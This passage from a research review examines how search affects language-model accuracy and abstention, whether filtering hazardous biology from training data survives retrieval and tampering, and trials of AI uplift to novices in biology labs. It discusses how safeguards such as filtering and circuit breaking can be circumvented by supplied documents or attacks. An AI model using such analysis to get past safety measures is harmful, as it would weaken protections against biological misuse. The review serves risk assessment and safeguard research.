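Later scores on Seal-0 are higher but hard to compare. Wizwand's *Agent Capability Evaluation on SEAL 0*, a leaderboard from February 2026, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 53.4% and GPT-5 at 51.4%, 8 points above GPT-5's score in the original study. LLM Stats' *Seal-0* ranks Kimi K2.5 first at 57.4%. *Glasseek* (October 2026) reports 50.0% for a search agent with 9 billion weights but 28.0% for GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-5. Differences in tools and settings probably explain much of this variation. With 111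 questions, a score near 50% also has a margin of error of about 9 points, so most of these scores are too close to rank.

### More thinking and better documents

More thinking did not reliably help on Seal-0. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, o3 answered 13, 19 and 16 questions correctly, and o4-mini answered 7, 6 and 5. Pham and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning makes models rely more on misleading results. Differences of a few questions are too small to establish this, but the scores make a large benefit from more thinking unlikely for these models.

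GPT-4.1 got 48.0% of Seal-Hard questions right when the prompt contained only the helpful document for each question, compared with 20.5% when it searched. It still failed about half the questions, although one document may not always have been enough. One question asks how many offices Google has opened in certain regions since January 2022, and the annotators answered it by comparing two versions of a Wikipedia page.

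Distractors hurt weaker models most. When the helpful document came first, increasing the number of distractors from 12 to 30 reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 24.0% to 3.9%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 32.7% to 29.5%.

People also found the questions hard. Five researchers who had not written any of them tried 50 from Seal-Hard with unlimited Google searches and averaged 38.8%, while o3 got 28.0%. When given five pages, one correct and four misleading or contradictory, the researchers averaged 50.4%. GPT-5 wasn't part of this comparison, but its 63.8% on the full set suggests that the best models no longer trail the researchers' average.

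### Questions about the day's news

On ordinary news questions, the main difficulty was finding the right page. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day articles from six regional BBC services. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, followed by Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (90.4%), GPT-5 (85.0%) and GPT-4o mini (69.0%). In a separate one-day test, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points when the chatbots had to answer without options.

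Three models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. They attributed 38.8% to finding no adequate page and 32.7% to relying on a page with different details, but only 3.3% to misreading the right page. All three agreed on just over half of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain.

SealQA's results differ from those on the news questions because it was built from questions that models fail, many of which require counting or comparing. Most of the news questions required a single detail, which a model can easily find once it has the article.

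Pages can give different details without contradicting each other. A BBC Hindi article said Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, while English-language sources said 10–12%. The figures may have covered different groups or periods, and chatbots that used the English sources gave the wrong one for the question. All six chatbots did worst on Hindi questions, averaging 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other services. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

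Suzgun and colleagues also switched search off for the questions from the US and Canada service. Accuracy fell by 31–46 points, to 51–61%. This is strong evidence that search supplied knowledge, since the models' training had ended before these events. The remaining accuracy is still well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. If a model can work out a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, a score of 57% implies

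$$k + \frac{1-k}{5} = 0.57, \qquad k \approx 0.46$$

Background knowledge may therefore have settled almost half of the questions, for example by making some of the options implausible.

### Built-in search and weak queries

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested whether models search when they need to. The first part has 783 questions about facts from before the models' training ended, and the second has 288 about things that changed afterwards, such as who currently runs a company. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 could make up to two searches per question. Kale had checked that a simple Google search gave the answer in the first result or two.

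On the older facts, search raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 52.3% to 84.6% and Claude Haiku's from 41.4% to 74.7%. These facts could have been in the training data, so search may have helped the models recall some of them. When Claude Haiku searched, it corrected 246 wrong answers, replaced 26 right answers with wrong ones, and failed to correct another 117. The corresponding counts for GPT-5-mini don't match its overall score, because they allow at most 77.5% accuracy even if it answered every question correctly when it did not search.

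On the newer facts, GPT-5-mini got 68.4% right and Claude Haiku 60.8%. Accuracy was lower when a model searched twice, which Kale attributes to weak queries. But models may search twice because a question is harder, and the study did not examine what the searches returned. Some errors had another cause, since GPT-5-mini didn't search at all for 36 of the 288 questions and got all of them wrong. Those made up about 40% of its errors.

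### Declining to answer

Search can't answer some questions because they ask about something that hasn't happened, assume something false or leave out a necessary detail. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compares such questions with similar answerable ones. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is unanswerable because "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state, while "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?" has one answer.

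The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and Kimi K2, on about 1,200 questions. With search on, the models could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question. *Answer accuracy* is the share of answerable questions a model gets right. *Abstention accuracy* is the share of unanswerable questions where it declines to answer, asks for clarification or expresses enough uncertainty. The table gives the averages.

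| Unanswerable because | Answer accuracy, no search → search (%) | Abstention accuracy, no search → search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 40.7 → 60.2 | 65.0 → 60.4 |
| The question assumes something false | 50.8 → 65.3 | 69.6 → 60.7 |
| The question leaves out a detail | 73.8 → 80.6 | 27.7 → 22.0 |

Overall, search raised answer accuracy from 55.5% to 68.8%, a gain of 13.3 percentage points, and lowered abstention accuracy from 54.7% to 47.7%, a loss of 7.0 points. The study reports these changes in relative terms, as a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss. The loss in abstention accuracy is smaller when recalculated from the individual models' scores, which average 53.6% without search, not 54.7%.

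One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of the loss. Its abstention accuracy fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight models lost about 2.5 points on average and Kimi K2 improved slightly. Search therefore made most of these models only slightly less likely to decline to answer.

Instructions had a larger effect. Telling six of the models that declining was acceptable raised abstention accuracy from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered answer accuracy by only 1.5 points. The models could evidently recognize many unanswerable questions but tried to answer them anyway.

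The study measures wasted searching by *tokens per correctness*:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question q, g is the number of output tokens, x the number of input tokens and s the number of searches. Declining to answer an unanswerable question counts as correct. Search doubled the average cost, from 382 to 765. For o4-mini, raising reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the cost but raised answer accuracy by only 0.5 points and lowered abstention accuracy by 1.2 points.

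Models declined to answer 89–99% of the time when all the relevant evidence in the retrieved pages indicated that a question was unanswerable, but only 16–20% of the time when all of it seemed to support an answer. Some of this gap may arise because searches for obviously unanswerable questions return clearer pages. Pages indicating that a question is unanswerable are also rare, since people mostly write about what they know.

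A model can detect a false assumption in a question and still choose the wrong answer. Suzgun and colleagues altered a detail in 100 news questions so that each contained a false assumption, and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected the false assumption in 78% of the questions but chose the right option in only 46%. GPT-5 detected it in 36% and chose the right option in 19%, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing.

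### Right answers and confidence without enough evidence

Joren and colleagues excluded the questions that models could answer without retrieved text, yet models still got many of the remaining questions right when the text was insufficient. The text had probably helped without containing the full answer. One example is the question of who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages describe it as a video game and name Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

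When a model answers correctly from a passage that lacks the full answer, the passage may have supplied one fact and elicited the inference that completes the answer. But some of these correct answers are lucky guesses, so their share overstates how often the passage elicits reasoning.

Giving models passages also made them decline fewer questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop is desirable, because many passages contained the answer. But models gave wrong answers to many questions when the passages didn't contain enough information, and Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of text may make models more confident.

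A page on the right subject should not raise confidence if a search would return it whether or not the model's guess was right. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{page})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{page})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{page} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{page} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

If the page is equally likely in both cases, the last fraction is 1 and a guess that was 40% likely to be right stays at 40%. Confidence can reasonably rise if the page cues a fact stored in the model, even though the page contains no evidence for the answer. Accuracy should then rise too.

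Kale reports that search made models overconfident, but the figures are doubtful. With search, the average gap between GPT-5-mini's stated confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.10 to 0.27. Overconfidence alone can't explain a gap that large, because at 84.6% accuracy the gap would have been only 0.154 even if the model had claimed complete certainty every time.

A developer can check whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question instead of relying on the model's confidence alone. Joren and colleagues combined the model's confidence with a second model's sufficiency label to decide when to withhold an answer. This raised the share of correct answers, among those the model gave, by up to 10%. Withholding every answer based on insufficient text would have discarded correct answers that models produced by combining the text with information from their training.

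## Models trained without hazardous knowledge and then given documents

Researchers usually have to infer what a model knew before it searched, but a developer who controls the training data can decide this in advance. In *data filtering*, the developer removes documents on a hazardous subject so that the model never learns it. This is meant to lower knowledge-based risk, the risk that a model helps someone do harm by providing or applying specialist knowledge. *Unlearning* has the same purpose but uses further training to erase or suppress what a model has already learned about the subject.

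Filtering hazardous knowledge out of training data matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers can't monitor how these models are used or recall them, and safeguards added after training tend not to last. Teaching a model knowledge it never had should be harder than undoing those safeguards. But people who download a filtered model can also connect it to a search engine.

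### Filtering out a subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment on filtering and retrieval together in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied mainly how they filtered that text. The filtering was meant to remove biological knowledge that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in making weapons.

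The filter has two stages:

- The first flags every document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which a language model compiled from research papers on the subject.
- In the second, a small language model trained on labeled examples reads the flagged documents and decides which ones to remove.

In one test, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The list includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". The second stage returns many of the harmless documents to the training data. The two stages together used less than 1% as much computation as training.

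The *strong filter* skipped the second stage and removed every document the list flagged. This was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a final part with more scientific text. The *weak filter* worked the same way in the main part but used both stages in the final part, where it removed 5.0%.

### Closed-book scores

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, many of which are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three other models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone.

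The researchers removed those 405 questions from the multiple-choice test. They also made a second test in which the model never sees the options together, and its choice is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability after the question. Guessing would score 25% on either test. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Training data | Multiple choice (%) | Options scored separately (%) | MMLU (%) |
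|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

The filtered models did no better than guessing, or barely better, when the options were scored separately. On multiple choice, they scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. After the same correction for guessing as for the news questions, the unfiltered model answered an estimated 24% of the questions from knowledge and the filtered models 12–14%, so filtering removed only about half of the knowledge.

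That estimate probably overstates what the filtered models know, because the remaining questions may still contain clues. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately falsified biology documents, and scores often went up, even though false documents should not teach correct answers. The researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models use clues in the questions.

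The filtered models might also have scored lower because filtering had removed examples of multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers further trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 such questions, excluding any that the keyword list flagged. Both models improved by about 2 points, so the gap between them remained.

### With the answer on the page

For the retrieval test, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write questions based on 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the hazardous part of their data. They wanted questions that an expert could answer without the abstract, but that a non-expert would find hard without it and trivial with it.

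The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when the abstract was in the prompt. One paragraph was enough to make up for missing knowledge on questions like these. This is strong evidence that the abstract supplied knowledge, since the researchers had tried to keep such papers out of the training data.

However, the test covers only the easiest use of a document. The researchers chose an abstract that contained the answer, and the model only had to pick the matching option. It did not have to search, combine sources or detect errors in a source.

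O'Brien and colleagues also tried *circuit breaking*, further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Filtered models with this safeguard were less likely to answer correctly, even when the prompt contained the answer. Developers can therefore limit how well a model uses a supplied text, but filtering alone is not enough. No combination of safeguards in the study withstood the strongest attack the researchers tried.

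### Three premises

The argument that filtering lowers knowledge-based risk needs three premises:

- The model lacks the knowledge.
- A user or search tool cannot readily provide it.
- A model given the text cannot apply it well.

If the first premise is false, filtering has failed at the start. The second and third can partly make up for each other, since a model that reads well gains nothing from a document nobody can find. Each premise can also be true to a degree. Suppose a task has several steps, each of which requires one piece of specialist knowledge. Write k for the probability that the model already has that piece, f for the probability that a search finds it, and u for the probability that the model then uses it correctly. The probability of getting a step right is

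$$p = k + (1-k)\,f\,u$$

If an unfiltered model has k = 0.6 and a filtered one has k = 0.1 (invented numbers), a closed-book test would show a gap of 50 percentage points. If f and u are both 0.9, search raises the unfiltered model to 0.92 and the filtered one to 0.83, shrinking the gap to about 10 points.

The gap grows again when a task has many steps. The unfiltered model has about a 45% chance of getting ten steps right in a row, and the filtered model has about a 15% chance. If sources are scarce and f is only 0.2, these chances fall to about 2% and practically zero. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. A model that checks its work and tries again would do better on long tasks, and the filtered model might close more of the gap.

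### Is the knowledge really missing?

O'Brien and colleagues continued training the filtered models on unrelated text, and the models' scores on the hazardous subject did not improve. The models also relearned the subject slowly when the researchers reintroduced it. Both results suggest that most of the knowledge was absent, not just suppressed. They are better evidence of this than wrong closed-book answers, which may only be recall failures.

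This depends on the filter finding the right documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls getting good labels at scale a critical challenge, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, show what happens without good labels. They trained models with 800 million weights and treated subjects such as virology and cybersecurity as hazardous. They measured the results with a *compute ratio*, where 0.5 for virology means the filtered model predicts virology texts only as well as an unfiltered model did halfway through its training.

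When only half of the training data had labels, filtering left an average ratio of 0.85 on the subjects it was supposed to remove, so the models had still learned most of that material. Roland and colleagues' method directs what the model learns about each hazardous subject into a separate part of the network, which the developer can switch off. With the same incomplete labels, this method gave an average ratio of 0.60.

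A more precise filter removes individual words instead of whole documents. If a news report on a war includes two sentences about a disease, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole report. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering by word, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. They trained a classifier to mark the medical tokens, then either stopped the model from learning to predict those tokens or replaced them with a placeholder.

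Replacing the tokens slowed the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, 7,000-fold in learning medicine, meaning that an unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well after 1/7,000 of the computation. Document filtering slowed learning about 30-fold. These factors make the differences in prediction sound larger than they are, because each further improvement takes much more computation than the last. But the token-filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores in subjects unrelated to biology and medicine held up.

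Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for document filtering than O'Brien and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien's filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Among Rathi and Radford's largest models, those trained with document filtering were only 1.5 times as resistant as those that underwent unlearning, while those trained with token replacement were 13 times as resistant. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods, so the advantage of filtering documents may vary widely.

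Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behavior. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text, and found that this did not reliably make them more resistant to tampering. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to comply from almost any part of its training data.

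### What a search can find

The second premise is weakest for published facts. Much of a model's training data comes from the public web, which search engines also index, and a page that a developer deletes from the training data stays online.

The premise is much stronger for practical know-how, such as recognizing when a laboratory procedure is starting to go wrong, because people learn much of this by doing the work and never write it down. But filtering provides little of that protection, since an unfiltered model could not have learned unwritten knowledge from text either.

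Filtering probably makes the most difference for knowledge that a model can learn in training but a search can't easily find. This knowledge may be in books that aren't free online, in passing remarks on old forums, or spread across thousands of documents that the model combines in training.

A model trained without hazardous knowledge may also be worse at searching for it. Search agents use their own knowledge to write queries, so a model trained without a subject's technical terms may be unable to write useful ones. The test in *Deep Ignorance* could not detect this effect because the researchers supplied the right abstract.

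O'Brien and colleagues also reply that if a search tool can find hazardous information, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. This is convincing for a single fact on an easily found page, but less so when someone has to find, understand and combine many technical sources, because a model can do much of that work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. The advantage could have come from knowledge stored in the models, which filtering would reduce, or from the models' skill in explaining and combining public sources, which filtering might leave intact.

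### Reading an answer and working from a text

The third premise fails for questions that a model can answer by reading a paragraph. Whether it fails for longer tasks depends partly on what else the model knows.

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that related knowledge is often enough for a model to reason about a concept it lacks, once a user describes that concept. In the paper's example, a developer removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still needs to know what cats are, and what "big" and "striped" mean, to talk about other animals. A user can then define a tiger as a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. The same would be true of a model that had never seen tigers mentioned in training. The paper concludes that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs while people are using it.

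The paper reports no experiments, and a hazardous procedure is much harder to convey than the definition of a tiger. But its argument implies a tradeoff in filtering training data. A precise filter leaves in ordinary biology, which keeps the model useful to students and doctors but would also help it understand a hazardous document that someone gives it. A broader filter would weaken that understanding, but it would also make the model less useful to legitimate users.

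The premise has more support in multi-step work. The models in DeR2 made many errors even when given the necessary concepts. Nobody had filtered the subject out of their training data, so a model trained without it would probably do worse.

Filtering can severely handicap a model. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could repeat medical words from a question but almost always misused them, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. However, these were small models answering without documents, and a much larger model might learn what a bone cyst is from the first page it retrieved.

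### Who controls the search

A company that runs its model on its own servers can make the second premise true by restricting what the model can search. To serve legitimate researchers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest offering everyone the same filtered model but connecting it to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users. Roland and colleagues' method could do something similar without a database, because the company could switch on the virology part of the network for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

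Rathi and Radford also point out that a model that has to work through an unfamiliar subject will write more while thinking than one that knows the answer. This gives monitoring software more text in which to recognize a dangerous request. Filtering could therefore help even if search eventually supplies the missing facts, as long as the company monitors the model.

Nobody can monitor an open-weight model's thinking or restrict its searches. Developers also need data filtering most for these models, which have few other lasting safeguards. The remaining protection depends on how hard the missing material is to get.

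Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion about models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins but had little effect on predictions about other proteins. However, anyone with the removed sequences could restore the lost performance cheaply, and most of those sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

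Such data can be harder to obtain for language models. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000. That cost is a much greater obstacle to retraining a model than to looking something up, because a search needs only the few documents relevant to the question.

A closed-book hazard test measures only what a model knows without documents. It can overstate that knowledge when the questions contain clues, and it can understate what the model can do with a search engine. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss on biology-related tasks with access to a web browser, to find out how capable it could become in biology. The model still scored below o3, an OpenAI model with closed weights. This setup is closer to how a determined user would work, but OpenAI didn't compare filtered and unfiltered versions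 of the same model, so the results can't show how much protection filtering would add.

### From small models to current ones

Filtering has a larger closed-book effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford found this for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, Roland and colleagues for 50 million to 5 billion, and Maiwald and colleagues for protein models with 8 million to 3 billion. Roland and colleagues suggest that this is because small models mostly learn how language works in general, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn the details of a subject, which requires documents about it.

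Filtering would probably produce a wider closed-book gap in current models than in those of *Deep Ignorance*, because current models are far larger. Roland and colleagues caution that they have not confirmed that the gap keeps widening with model size at that scale. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses.

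The ability to use documents also grows, which weakens the third premise. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak for their size, and the researchers had not trained them to follow instructions or search. If such models can extract an answer stated in a document, current ones can too. Current models can also write their own queries, compare sources and reason before answering. The small models' failures are therefore weak evidence of how a large filtered model would handle a long task with a search engine.

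The 2026 studies did not test what models trained without hazardous knowledge can do when given documents. Roland and colleagues measured how well models predict text. Rathi and Radford, and Maiwald and colleagues, mentioned retrieval as a possible weakness but did not test it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists online retrieval among the limits on what training alone can guarantee.

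A direct test would compare a large filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, both using the same search engine, on single questions and on problems with many steps. Medicine would suit this test because it is mostly harmless, is well documented, and has difficult cases that no single page resolves.

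## Novices with the internet alone and with AI as well

Several trials have compared people who have only the internet with people who also have an AI model. Both groups can search for the same published facts, so a difference in their results, usually called uplift, should come mainly from the model's help in finding information, selecting what matters, explaining it or applying it.

A trial with only these two groups can't show how much of the AI's help depends on knowledge in the model's weights. A third group with the internet and a model trained on filtered data would help show that.

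In an early comparison for the research organization RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, 2024) had teams of experts play malicious groups planning a hypothetical attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model (RAND, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, 2024). RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk.

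Walsh (2024) argued that this result and a similar one from the same period were too limited to be conclusive. RAND's study had only 15 small teams, so a few unusually capable people could have shifted the comparison. The teams also had to write only a plan, which can look sound on paper and still fail in a laboratory.

In a later Anthropic trial, groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a plan, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to a stricter safety designation for Claude Opus 4.

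### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps with the laboratory work itself. They recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Half came from biological sciences, so many knew the subject but were new to laboratory work.

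The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to the internet alone and 77 to the internet and AI. From late June to late August 2025, participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions. Firewalls blocked the internet-only group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries on search pages. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had taken a four-hour course on using AI before being assigned to a group.

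The five tasks were measuring small volumes, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the materials were harmless and the tasks did not form a complete working process. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, and assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

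The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was success in all three of the middle tasks. Five of the 76 people with the internet alone succeeded (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The ratio of the two rates is

$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

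### Only nine people finished

Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes. They planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. After the trial, but before learning who was in which group, the researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level. Still, only nine people completed the three tasks.

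With so few successes, the trial could reliably detect only very large effects. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had roughly a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

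This interval is for an average over easy and hard tasks, so it doesn't rule out a much larger effect on one of the hard tasks, although the researchers take its upper end as evidence against any larger effect. In the cell task, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, so the ratio would have been only 1.8 even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded.

The cell task also gave the clearest sign of a benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, 13.5 percentage points more than in the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded, and the corresponding probability was 2.5%.

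That second figure is below the usual 5% threshold only because the test ignored differences in the other direction. Counting both would double it to about 5%. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a promising result more likely to occur by chance. Still, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner in this task, so a real benefit is plausible.

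People with AI generally got further even when they did not finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps are not independent, because anyone who never starts a task misses all its later steps. In a separate analysis of how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was 81–96%, depending on the task. AI seems to have helped people get started, and some of them might have finished with more time.

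### Where the help ran out

The chat records suggest why the AI group's early lead rarely led to finished tasks. Participants easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For DNA assembly, the models had to analyze sequences and recommend specific materials, and they often made mistakes. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct ones at a similar rate. AI apparently helped participants find an approach faster but didn't make it easier to choose the right materials.

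An expert could have caught some of these errors or asked a better question. Novices may not know that an answer is wrong, so they can fail to benefit from a model that an expert would find useful. They can also leave out information the model needs. The models could interpret images, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one.

Heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells than lighter users. This is weak evidence that AI didn't help, because people who are struggling may ask more questions.

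Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Practical know-how, such as recognizing healthy cells by eye, is easier to demonstrate than to describe in text. But it need not be a strong barrier, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells with no teacher. Hong and colleagues describe this rate as much higher than anticipated, although their planning figure was 53% and they observed 55.3%.

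### Larger gains at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, found much larger gains on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. Their figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, where the odds are p/(1 − p) and p is the probability of a right answer. Accuracy rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%.

Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with AI. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer task each. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

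| Task | Internet alone (%) | Internet and AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology questions | 5.1 | 27.7 |
| Questions about human pathogens | 10.4 | 41.3 |
| Programming task in biology | 16.7 | 77.8 |
| Long virology task with the key paper supplied | 58.2 | 53.4 |

The last task gives the most direct evidence of what a model adds to search. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper behind the task, and the AI group did no better than the internet group. They suggest that participants therefore had to read a paper rather than search for literature. If so, much of the AI group's advantage on other tasks came from finding the right information or recalling it from the model's weights, and less from explaining or applying it.

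However, this is only one task. The researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions for it, and some models refused to help. A fairer test would use several tasks and give the key document to half the people in each group.

Models working alone often beat the novices using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, a model alone scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices with AI. The models answered from a plain prompt, apparently without search, so they probably had much of the necessary knowledge in their weights. Novices missed some of this knowledge because they didn't ask for it or rejected correct answers. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

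Novices with AI beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, by 27.8% to 21.1%, but a few participants had found the exam's questions online. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Since the experts had only 15–30 minutes per question and no AI, this doesn't mean the novices had become as capable as experts.

### Tasks, models, skill or practice

The choice of models can't explain much of the difference between the two studies, because both took place around mid-2025 and gave people largely the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

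Skill in using AI may explain some of it. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience testing models or writing prompts, while many of the laboratory novices probably had little experience beyond the four-hour course. But even the more experienced group did worse with the models than the models could do alone.

The need for hands-on practice seems the obvious explanation, but it can't fully account for the missing gain. Suppose that a person must first find a workable method, with probability m, and then carry it out, with probability h. If AI improves only the first step, the ratio of success rates is

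$$\frac{m_{\text{AI}}\,h}{m_{\text{net}}\,h} = \frac{m_{\text{AI}}}{m_{\text{net}}}$$

and h cancels out. For example, if AI raised m from 0.2 to 0.6 and h was 0.3 for everyone, success would rise from 6% to 18%. A hard practical step makes success rare and an effect difficult to detect, but AI would still triple the rate. The interval for the laboratory trial just excludes a gain that large.

The calculation assumes the two steps are independent. If people who are good at laboratory work are also good at searching, those who could carry out a method would usually have found one without AI, and AI would add less.

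AI may also have given less of an advantage in finding a method than in answering written questions. The laboratory participants had up to 156 hours, long enough for the internet group to find published methods and videos. Participants could also learn from failed attempts, whereas someone answering a written question usually gets no sign that the answer is wrong. Differences between the tasks therefore probably explain more of the gap in results than differences between the models do, and practical skill makes the laboratory result much less certain.

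Researchers could test this by giving a third laboratory group a correct written method and list of materials. If its members still failed about as often as the others, lack of practical skill would be the main obstacle. If most succeeded, the obstacle would be finding and selecting information, which better models could help with.

### From mid-2025 to late 2026

A null result with mid-2025 models doesn't establish how much risk late-2026 models pose. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks of the laboratory trial. Some failures came from wrong sequences and materials, which better models should suggest less often. People are also gaining experience with AI, and software that connects models to laboratory tools could reduce the need for manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

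Test scores have risen since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 58% on the practical virology questions, where experts average about 22%. But models already did well on such tests in 2025, when they made little measurable difference to finished laboratory work, so the higher scores are a reason to repeat the trial and not a substitute for it.

Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds:

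- CB-1 means that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- CB-2 means that it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the first threshold, CB-1, but not the second. The CB-1 rating is deliberately cautious because Anthropic considers it hard to be sure that any model has crossed that threshold. This caution is consistent with the laboratory trial, which did not rule out a considerable benefit.

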